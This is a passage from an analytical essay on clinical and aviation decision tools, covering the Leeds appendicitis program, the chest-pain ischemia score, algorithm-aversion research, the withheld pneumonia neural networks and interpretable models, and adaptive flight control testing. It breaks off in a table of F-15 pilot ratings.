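The program's own accuracy also fell outside Leeds. In the 1986 study, its most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases staff entered, compared with 91.8% in the first trial. Liu and colleagues compared tests of the program by their diagnostic odds ratio, which here is the odds that the program indicates appendicitis in a patient who has it, divided by the odds that it does so in a patient who does not. A useless test scores 1. The Leeds program scored 2,854 in the 1972 report and 2.88 in an independent Norwegian test in 1987. The Norwegian test was small, but across all the tools for abdominal pain that Liu and colleagues reviewed, the ratio was about eight times higher where the developers had built the tool than at other hospitals.

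In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested two Bayesian programs on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. One was right in 48–59% of cases and the other in 56–62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. He concluded that such programs had "no useful role" in diagnosing abdominal pain. That goes too far, since one of the two did not cover gynecological and urinary causes, and a program can help a doctor without being more accurate overall. Still, the test was large, and both programs were less accurate than the doctors.

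Hasman gives two reasons why the program was less accurate at other hospitals. Doctors there understood the terms on the form differently, and the mix of patients was different. At Whipps Cross, only 6% of the patients with abdominal pain had appendicitis. If the worked example used 6 and 94 in place of 35 and 65, the same two findings would imply a 47% probability of appendicitis, but a program with the old table would still print 88%.

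### How use ended

In 1987 seven health districts in North West England introduced the system on trial. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two were still using it routinely after twelve months. They interviewed key staff, including each district's chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system, and clerical workers. A lack of support from consultants, a negative attitude among junior doctors, and a shortage of clerks had undermined the system. The groups they name do not include junior doctors, so the account of the junior doctors' attitude may be second-hand.

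The shortage of clerks mattered because the 1986 results had depended on extra staff. A district that bought the computer without hiring a research assistant was getting only part of the system studied. Hospitals in the study had obtained the computer's advice in about three quarters of possible cases, but research assistants had operated the computer in two out of five of those. The assistants had also followed up patients and told doctors whether their diagnoses had been right.

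Use also faded at one of the eight original centres. Staff there consulted the computer in 64% of cases at first, but this fell to 10% as they lost interest. By January 1989, computer-aided diagnosis for abdominal pain was "little used", according to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989).

Some hospitals kept using the program. Airedale, a district hospital in Yorkshire that had adopted it before the 1986 study, used it for years. The long-term users also provide the best evidence that the computer improved results beyond what the forms did alone. When it was unavailable, their rates of perforated appendices and unnecessary operations moved back towards the old levels, although doctors were still filling in the forms. The computer may still have helped more by reminding doctors that their results were being tracked than by giving advice.

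### Distrust, time and the size of the loss

The direct evidence suggests that lack of time discouraged use more than distrust did. After the 1986 study, Adams and colleagues polled 100 users, of whom 76 replied. While 30.3% complained that the system took too long when they were busy, only four disapproved of it on principle. Almost all wanted it to be more widely available. The respondents had taken part in the project, so the poll may have missed outright opponents. In Wellwood's trial, doctors skipped the computer when they were overworked or thought the case too easy. Using it took them about five minutes, on top of three for the form, and Hasman considered five minutes far too long for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients a day. MYCIN's builders had also feared that doctors would object to the time their program took.

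Another hospital program for abdominal pain, also based on Bayes's theorem, provides a rough check on whether convenience affects use. In 1982 physicians had to reach it by telephone line from a terminal, which took six minutes, and they used it in 15% of cases. In 1991 a version on a personal computer took two minutes, and a different group of physicians used it in 44% of cases. The second group also rated the program as more reliable, so even here it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from convenience and how much from trust.

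Doctors can also ignore a program because they trust their own diagnoses and see no reason to spend five minutes checking them. Hasman describes a study of a different system, for treating fractures, in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses but right in less than 60% of cases.

Distrust may still lie behind two of the three causes in the North West, since a consultant who doubted the program would not have supported it. Such doubts would have been partly justified, because the favorable trials came mainly from the developers, independent tests were much less favorable, and a district could not know how accurate the program would be on its own patients without testing it there. The program's reliability was hard to verify, and more local evidence might have ended its use as easily as extended it. Clyma and Lancaster did not identify a lack of explanations as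 a cause.

Adams and colleagues estimated that fewer operations, fewer tests and shorter stays had saved £210,000 in direct costs over two years. Similar results at every hospital in the National Health Service would save about £5 million a year. They also gave a higher estimate of £23 million a year by pricing each night in hospital at its average total cost, which a hospital recovers only if it uses the empty bed. The system cost each centre £2,500 for hardware, £500 a year for maintenance and, in some places, about £3,000 a year for an assistant. Even with an assistant at every centre, eight centres would have spent about £76,000 over the two years.

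But these savings came from the whole package. If they rose in line with accuracy, the computer's share, eight points out of 19, would be worth about £2 million of the £5 million a year. On Friedman and Wyatt's figure of one point out of 27, it would be worth less than £200,000. Hospitals could have had the rest from forms and feedback, without asking doctors to trust a computer. Liu and colleagues called a paper checklist 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the program. That ratio appears to compare the price of one sheet of paper, which serves one patient, with the price of a handheld computer that could serve thousands, so it greatly overstates the advantage of paper.

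## The chest-pain score and the effect of seeing a tool err

Lack of time explains much of why doctors stopped using the Leeds program, but it doesn't explain what happened to a simpler American tool for patients with chest pain. The acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument estimates the probability that an emergency patient has acute cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack or unstable angina. A doctor can calculate this probability in a minute or less.

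In the early 1980s American hospitals admitted 1.5 million people a year to coronary care units, wards that monitor the heart continuously, because doctors suspected ischemia. About half turned out not to have it. The chest-pain score was supposed to reduce these admissions without sending home more people who were having heart attacks.

### Seven findings

Four of the findings come from the patient: whether they have pain in the chest or left arm, whether that pain is their main complaint, whether they have had a heart attack before, and whether they take nitroglycerin for chest pain. A flattened ST segment, a raised or lowered ST segment, and an abnormal T wave are the other three, and they come from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The ST segment and T wave follow the main spike of each heartbeat.

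The instrument combines the findings by logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₇*x*₇

Here *p* is the probability of ischemia, each *x* is 1 if the patient has the finding and 0 if not, and the *b*'s are weights fitted to the records of earlier patients. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each finding multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Fitting all the weights together reduces the double counting of related signs that was a problem in the Leeds program.

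*What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reproduces a pocket card that lists all 54 possible results, from 4% to 90%, so a doctor could check any answer. A patient whose main complaint is chest pain, with no relevant history and a normal ECG, has a 19% probability of ischemia, or odds of about 0.23 to 1. An abnormal T wave multiplies the odds by about 3.1, which gives 42%. A raised or lowered ST segment multiplies them by about 5. With both signs, the odds are about 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

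### The trial in six hospitals

Pozen, D'Agostino and Selker developed the instrument from data on 2,801 patients and published a trial of it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1984. The trial covered 2,320 patients in six New England hospitals, from city teaching hospitals to rural ones. A research assistant entered the findings into a programmable calculator, which took 20 seconds, and gave the doctor the result. Among patients without ischemia, admissions to coronary care fell by 30%. The share of coronary-care admissions that proved unnecessary fell from 44% to 33%. Pozen and colleagues estimated that widespread use could prevent more than 250,000 admissions a year.

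They reported no increase in missed diagnoses, but in *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), a letter to the journal, an emergency physician pointed out that the rate had been 2.5% without the instrument and 3.3% with it.

### Two patients out of 71

Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, wanted to know whether the tool would work in a community hospital without a research team to run it. They trained the emergency staff of a 250-bed hospital in Pittsburgh, gave them reprints of the original studies and replaced the calculator with a worksheet. At first they randomized patients, with all worksheets asking the same questions but only half including a table for looking up the probability.

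The score stayed accurate. The predicted and actual numbers of patients with ischemia correlated closely (0.925), and the score averaged 52.5% for patients with ischemia and 28.1% for those without. The effect on diagnosis was less clear. Among 16 patients whom doctors sent to the intermediate care unit, which took lower-risk cases, the share of mistaken ischemia diagnoses was 71% without the score and zero with it. Among 22 patients in the coronary care unit, it was 18% without the score and 45% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Corey and Merenstein did not claim an overall benefit.

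The staff had enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6%. Corey and Merenstein then dropped the consent forms and the randomization, put the worksheets in a dispenser and told doctors to use them as they saw fit. Doctors used the score for two of the next 71 eligible patients (2.8%). Use fell after the tool became easier to use, so the time it took is a poor explanation for the low use. The researchers were also less visible in this phase, and their presence had probably encouraged use before.

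Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the score most. None thought it gave them any new information, and none wanted to keep using it. Only one thought the time it took was a problem.

More than one doctor also complained, without prompting, about the findings that went into the score. A patient with an old right bundle branch block, a long-standing and often harmless fault in the heart's electrical wiring, could get the same score as a patient whose ECG showed a heart attack in progress. The score counts certain abnormalities on the trace regardless of their cause, which a doctor can often recognize. After seeing such an obvious error, doctors found the score less credible in later cases. It was not unreasonable to extend their doubt beyond patients with a bundle branch block, since a tool that makes one obvious mistake may make others that are harder to spot.

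These doctors had a model simple enough to check by hand and published evidence that it was accurate, and they were free to overrule it. Distrust contributed to the low use, but it came from an error they had seen and understood. They might have trusted an opaque score for longer.

### One decision in sixteen

Corey and Merenstein also thought the benefit was too rare for doctors to notice. They calculated that the 30% reduction in the 1984 trial meant a changed decision for only about one in 16 patients with chest pain. Even then the benefit is hard to see, because a patient who safely goes home looks the same whether or not the score changed the decision.

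The six doctors had little experience with the score by which to judge it. They had handled 64% of the 58 enrolled patients, or about six each, and only about half of those patients' worksheets had the table, so each doctor saw a score roughly three times during the randomized phase. If the score changes one decision in 16, the chance that it changes none in three is (15/16)³, or 82%. Most of the doctors had probably never seen it help, but a single patient with bundle branch block was enough to show them its weakness.

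In a commentary published with Corey and Merenstein's article, the physician Stephen Gehlbach offered other reasons. Doctors worry more about missing a disease than about treating someone who doesn't have it, but most decision tools advise them to do less. Doctors also overrate their own intuition, and they feel more threatened by a tool that competes with their thinking than by a new scanner. Gehlbach cited a study of skull X-rays in which almost 80% of the requests were for patients who met none of the criteria on a well-publicized list. The doctors who ordered them disagreed with the criteria, felt pressure from patients and colleagues, or regarded an X-ray as routine, but fear of malpractice suits was not an issue.

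Six interviews at one hospital can't show why doctors in general avoid such tools, and the interviews left out doctors who had hardly tried the score. The low use is less likely to be specific to that hospital, because Green and Mehr cite a second trial in which doctors could choose whether to use a decision tool for chest pain and again tended not to.

### Experiments on seeing an algorithm err

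Psychologists had met similar resistance long before. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human and statistical forecasts on questions such as who would do well at college or violate parole, and concluded that the statistical ones were better. A later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, covering 136 studies, found an average advantage of 10% for statistical forecasts. People often preferred a human forecaster anyway, and for decades most explanations for this preference relied on anecdote.

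In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one explanation in five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used details from business-school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. One group first saw how the model performed on 15 students, a second saw how they performed themselves, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. In other experiments, participants predicted the rank of US states by number of airline passengers, or chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

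The model did better than people in every experiment. People made 15–29% more error than the model in predicting students' success and 90–97% more in ranking states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 participants who had seen both the model's results and the human's, 610 had seen the model do better. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.0–3.2 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform, and 2.5–2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

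Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also lists false expectations among the causes of algorithm aversion, and cites an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err.

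This result counts against the idea that people will use a capable tool once they can verify its reliability. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people accurate evidence in the tool's favor, and people used it less. But participants saw the evidence one forecast at a time, so each error stood out, and a comparison of average errors might have had a different effect. They were also students and online workers doing an unfamiliar task for small sums. Their experience resembles that of the Pittsburgh doctors, but the doctors had seen a mistake they would not have made themselves.

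*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendation raised the share of choices in the algorithm's favor from 66% to 73%, but made the final decisions less accurate. The Pittsburgh doctors already had complete control over how they used the score, so a lack of control can't explain their case.

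### People who prefer the algorithm

People are not averse to algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

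weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 150 to 156 pounds after being advised 163 has given the advice a weight of 6/13, or about 0.46. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was attributed to people. They relied more on the algorithm even though they learned nothing about how it worked.

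Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without showing participants any earlier results. Participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, while 66% chose it over their own. This is consistent with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also tended to favor the model, or were about evenly split, before they saw it make mistakes.

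When Logg and colleagues gave similar advice to 70 national security professionals, these experts largely ignored it, whether it came from people or an algorithm. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people. The professionals seem to have been overconfident rather than disliking algorithms in particular, and the same may be true of some radiologists who discount AI advice and some judges who override risk scores.

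Whether people prefer AI to humans depends on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of the first situation. A doctor who thinks a score adds nothing and that every patient is different would be in the second.

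*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covered two decades of experiments on consumers, found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years and was weaker in more realistic studies. This is only indirect evidence about doctors, but it weakens the argument that a general dislike of algorithms will keep future tools out of use.

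### How much the doctors lost

The Pittsburgh doctors may not have lost much by ignoring the score. *A tool for judging coronary care unit admission appropriateness* (1991) tested a revised version, which also used seven findings, and reported that the revision identified ischemia about as well as the original and seemingly about as well as physicians. A score that only matches physicians can still help them, but the possible gain is smaller than with a score that is clearly better than they are.

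Doctors may also learn from a tool without using it. Green and Mehr found that doctors in training at a 100-bed rural hospital had put 90% of patients with suspected ischemia in the coronary care unit in 1984 and 1985. In November 1987, Green presented this figure and explained the instrument at a department meeting. In the first half of 1988, before anyone had a card with the probabilities, the share was down to 56%.

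The planned trial started that July. For a year, Green and Mehr handed out the cards one week and took them back the next. Doctors sent 57% of patients to coronary care in weeks with the card and 53% in weeks without it. The doctors were already deciding about as well as the instrument could at its best. Afterwards they remembered the seven findings but not the probabilities. Green and Mehr showed that counting the findings, and treating more than two as positive, worked as well as the full formula.

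The meeting may not have caused the whole improvement. More than two years passed between the early and later figures, and new doctors arrived in that time. But patients' average scores had not changed significantly, and private physicians at the same hospital kept admitting patients at the old rate. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, also credited months of informal feedback. As in Leeds, much of the benefit may have come from making doctors pay attention to the right signs and to their own results.

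In a later trial, nobody even had to fill in a form. Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues (2006), in *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, used ECG machines that could print the revised score automatically, and switched this function on and off in alternate months at ten small Colorado hospitals and a clinic. Among 1,861 patients, diagnostic accuracy for heart attacks was 86.8% without the score and 89.0% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Decisions to admit, transfer or discharge patients did not change significantly either. Bias against the tool is unlikely to explain these results, because one of its developers, Harry Selker, was a co-author. But some doctors never saw the page with the score, and Westfall and colleagues could not tell how often anyone used it.

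The strongest evidence of a loss comes from a larger trial with automatic printing, *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), which covered 10,689 patients at ten hospitals. Among patients without ischemia, coronary-care admissions fell from 15% to 12% at hospitals with large coronary care units. The effect was greater for patients seen by unsupervised residents, who sent 56% of patients home with the score instead of 45%. Across the trial, appropriate admissions for heart attacks and unstable angina did not fall. Corey and Merenstein's emergency department also employed part-time residents, so the score might have helped the residents' patients more than those of the experienced staff.

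## The pneumonia networks withheld from patients

Doctors at the Pittsburgh hospital stopped trusting the chest-pain score after they saw it make an obvious error. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the same city trained neural networks to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers withheld them because of an error they had seen in a different model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team considered the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, the type of formula behind the chest-pain score.

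### Who could safely go home

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients who could safely take antibiotics at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Of these patients, 11% died in hospital. Each record held 46 findings, such as the patient's age, other diseases, temperature and laboratory results. The team built eight models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

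Researchers often compare such models by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues state that the networks reached 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, so the networks put 14 pairs in a hundred in the wrong order instead of 23. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

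The larger lead is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used this dataset to predict death, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients, but 0.829 when trained on 800. Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of choosing variables had made the regression worse. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, and a simple Bayesian model, the same type as the Leeds program, scored 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the best network model (0.863), which averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

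The eight models' results were even closer on the first dataset. Cooper and colleagues counted the deaths among patients each model predicted would survive, and the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The team would have needed about 450,000 patients on average to reliably distinguish the other models from logistic regression.

### How asthma came to look protective

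One of the eight methods learned if-then rules from the data, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they could see why the records might show the opposite. Hospitals knew that asthmatics were at risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The program learned the link between asthma and survival without learning that the treatment was the cause.

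Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home, but they are treated in intensive care, where only 6% die. Among other patients, 11% die. A model trained only on the records will rate asthmatics as low-risk. If a hospital uses the model to decide who can go home, it will send asthmatics home, and their death rate will rise from 6% to 20%. Caruana (2017) pointed out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the same model would be correct for an insurer that only wants to forecast deaths.

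The usual accuracy test could not have caught this error. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the asthmatics among them also died less often. A model with the error would score slightly better on the test than the same model without it.

### The reason for holding the networks back

Caruana and colleagues assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern as the rules. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics or without the asthma variable. They withheld the networks because nobody could tell what other such errors the networks contained. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might therefore have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. If only the network had learned this error, reading the rules would not reveal it.

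The logistic regression model had the same error about asthma. But it gives each finding a single weight, so the researchers could see that the weight for asthma was negative and change it to zero or a positive number. They could also check all the other weights for similar errors.

The researchers could have tested a network for the asthma error by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, though Caruana doesn't mention such a test in any of his accounts. This would have found only errors that somebody already suspected. A clinical trial might have revealed the rest, but only by exposing patients to them. Reading a model can reveal such errors before they harm anyone, and might have done so with Epic's sepsis tool.

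### What the earlier papers record

This account comes mainly from Rich Caruana, who trained the networks as a graduate student and was writing two decades later. The details vary. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues stated as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care. In 2017, Caruana wrote that the doctors had thought this probable, and that asthmatics probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled that he himself had advised against using the network. These versions are compatible, but Caruana had since made intelligible models his field, and the story is a good argument for them.

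The project's papers support parts of this account. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues called the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness, because it was hard to inspect what a network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it. They also stated the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home, which the asthma rule violates. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, gave a similar warning about the rule-learning method. Their list of inputs includes asthma, but neither paper mentions the asthma rule or a decision to withhold the networks.

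Both papers also suggest a more practical reason to prefer simple models. Ambrosino and colleagues wanted a model that a physician could work out on paper. One 1997 model needed only nine findings and ten numbers, while the network used all 46 findings and about 600 weights. Even a fully trusted network would have needed a computer and someone to enter the data, which had been a problem for MYCIN and the Leeds program.

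The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-authored, is harder to reconcile with the story. Its discussion presents the network as the best model and doesn't mention asthma or the danger of opacity. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's recommendations would cut admissions from 59.2% of patients to 42.6% and save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. The obstacle they named was that the necessary data were not yet readily available in electronic health records, which they thought might take another 10 to 15 years.

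They also assumed, as in 1997, that patients who did well in hospital would have done equally well at home. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of these had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital. If the network had learned an error like the one about asthma, the patients it put at risk would have been among those 132, and they would have counted as safe in the estimate.

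Caruana, who took part in the project, says the team did not use the networks on patients because they were opaque. This is still plausible, and because the networks did well in tests, the case is better evidence for the claim about distrust than MYCIN or the Leeds program. But the papers from the time do not confirm that opacity was the deciding reason, and missing data might have kept the networks out of hospitals anyway. Patients also lost little accuracy, because readable models did almost as well.

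### Models that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each finding. Their version, called a GA2M, also includes some pairs of findings:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, the *x*'s are the findings and β₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how much one finding adds to the risk score at each of its values. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of findings, and people can view it as a colored map. Logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms, where every curve is a straight line.

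The score starts at −2.2, which corresponds to an average risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, and being under 50 subtracts 0.27. If all the other contributions are zero, the older patient's risk is about 14% and the younger patient's about 8%. A doctor can follow this sum for any patient and see which findings contributed most.

The program first fits the curves for single findings. It then checks which pairs best explain the remaining errors, and keeps as many as improve predictions on data held back from the fitting. For pneumonia it kept ten of 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 graphs in all. Caruana and colleagues compared the result with other methods, and repeated the comparison on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

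| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single findings | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.857 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret. The table omits neural networks, but if the old networks beat logistic regression by 0.02, they would score about 0.86, level with the GA2M.

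The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its users could delete or redraw the asthma graph. Deleting the graph after training is safer than removing asthma from the data beforehand. Caruana warned that removing it would not solve the problem, presumably because the model would then partly attribute the lower risk to related findings such as wheezing. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed either pattern in the 1990s, which supports the team's fear that the networks contained other errors.

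Another graph looked odd because no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Caruana and colleagues called this surprising, although the 1997 paper had explained it in a note under a table.

Even a readable model requires human judgment. The risk curve for age jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether the jumps reflected retirement, different treatment of the very old or chance. The graphs show correlations, which would change if the researchers added or removed other findings. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, far too many to read in full, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. That explains individual predictions, but it would not reliably reveal a dangerous term that affects only a few people.

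### Accuracy against intelligibility

On the pneumonia data, a more accurate model did not have to be harder to understand, although many researchers had assumed it would be. Caruana told Microsoft Research that the trade-off was gone "for certain kinds of problems". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start, because explaining an opaque model after training it was likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause great harm. An explanation added afterwards only approximates the model, so it may omit a pattern that endangers patients. Rudin and others added in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy, and that most methods predict about equally well from tabular data, the kind that fits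 in a spreadsheet.

Later evidence mostly shows that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. It also cites a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. However, that study did not find interpretable models inherently easier to explain, which weakens the other half of Rudin's case.

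*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. A recent type of additive model was among the most accurate at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as patients who will live or die, so a hospital would have to try several. The study compared interpretable methods only with each other, so its results do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by rejecting opaque ones.

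*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did find a "real accuracy cost" to using an additive model, which had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for an opaque one. It also offers a reply to Rudin, because explanations of the opaque model preserved most of what the additive model would have shown. That is reassuring about the main patterns, but an error affecting one small group of patients would hardly change such an overall measure. A GA2M might have narrowed the accuracy gap. The additive model used splines, a type of smooth curve, and Caruana and colleagues had found that on the pneumonia data splines missed real detail and were little better than logistic regression.

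Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that this extra detail often makes the graphs in models such as GA2Ms too irregular for experts to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each graph to a single smooth hill or valley and uses only 15 of them. In predicting whether people had diabetes, it scored 0.824, compared with 0.831 for a standard GA2M. In predicting bicycle rentals, its typical error was a third larger. Even among models that count as intelligible, then, there is a trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking, and its size depends on the problem and on how closely people need to check the model.

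Additive models also do worse when the outcome depends on many findings acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data. Hospital records like those in the pneumonia project are tabular, so following Rudin's advice would probably have done its patients little harm. The case for interpretable models is weaker where data are plentiful and deep neural networks generally perform best.

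## Learning flight controllers that could not be certified

Doctors could choose whether to consult the Leeds program or the chest-pain score, but airlines need a regulator's approval for the software that flies a passenger aircraft. Since the 1960s engineers have tested flight controllers that adjust themselves in the air, partly in the hope of saving damaged aircraft. As of June 2024, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not certified one for civilian airspace. The obstacle, according to Jacklin's (2008) NASA paper *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, was that nobody had settled how to show that such software is safe.

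### How a controller adapts to damage

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer reads the pilot's stick movements and moves the control surfaces, the panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Settings called gains determine how strongly the computer reacts when the aircraft strays from the commanded motion. The best gains change with speed and altitude, so engineers usually work out a set for each flight condition and program the computer to look up the right one. This well-accepted method is called gain scheduling. Each set stays fixed, so engineers can test it thoroughly, but they can't prepare a set for every kind of damage.

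An adaptive controller adjusts its settings during flight according to how the aircraft responds. NASA tested one in a heavily modified F-15 fighter in 2006, and its pilots and engineers reported the results in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues). The controller received no information about which part had failed. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond, for instance how fast it would roll. A simplified model of the F-15's aerodynamics then calculated the control surface movements that should produce this response. Sensors measured the actual response, and conventional feedback worked to remove any difference between the two. Three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, learned to add a further correction.

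Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the learning rule for an improved version. In simplified notation it is:

correction = *W* · *B*

rate of change of *W* = −*G*(*ZB* + *L*|*Z*|*W*)

*B* is a list of inputs made from sensor readings, control commands and a constant, and *W* holds the weight on each input. *Z* measures the error between the desired and the actual motion. *G* sets how fast the weights change, and *L* keeps them from growing too large.

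Suppose half of the tail jams and the aircraft keeps rolling to the left. This error keeps changing the weight on the constant input until the network's correction cancels the roll. The aircraft then flies level, although nothing in the network identifies the tail as the cause.

*G* is hard to choose. If the weights change too slowly, the correction comes too late to help the pilot. If they change too fast, the controller overreacts to errors and sensor noise, and the aircraft starts to oscillate. Jacklin reported that engineers had to find acceptable values by trial and error, usually in a detailed simulation.

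### Flight tests with simulated damage

The F-15 had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, which kept it stable by moving whenever its nose rose or fell. In one simulated failure, the engineers made the canards respond wrongly, which made the aircraft less stable. In the other, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable halves of the horizontal tail, either in its normal position for level flight (the trim position) or two or four degrees away.

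Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and then tried to keep a gunsight on it through a tight turn. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. A separate scale measured pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make it swing back and forth. These are some of the ratings from the turning task, first without the network and then with it:

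| Simulated failure | Pilot | Moving the sight onto the target | Holding it there | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards respond wrongly | A | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Stabilator frozen at trim | A | 5 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Stabilator frozen at trim | B | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 to 5 | 2 → 5 |
| Stabilator frozen 2° from trim | B | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 6 | 2 → 4 |
| Stabilator frozen 4° from trim | A | 5 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4 |

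*Pilot B rated up-and-down and sideways control separately; the table shows the up-and-down ratings.*

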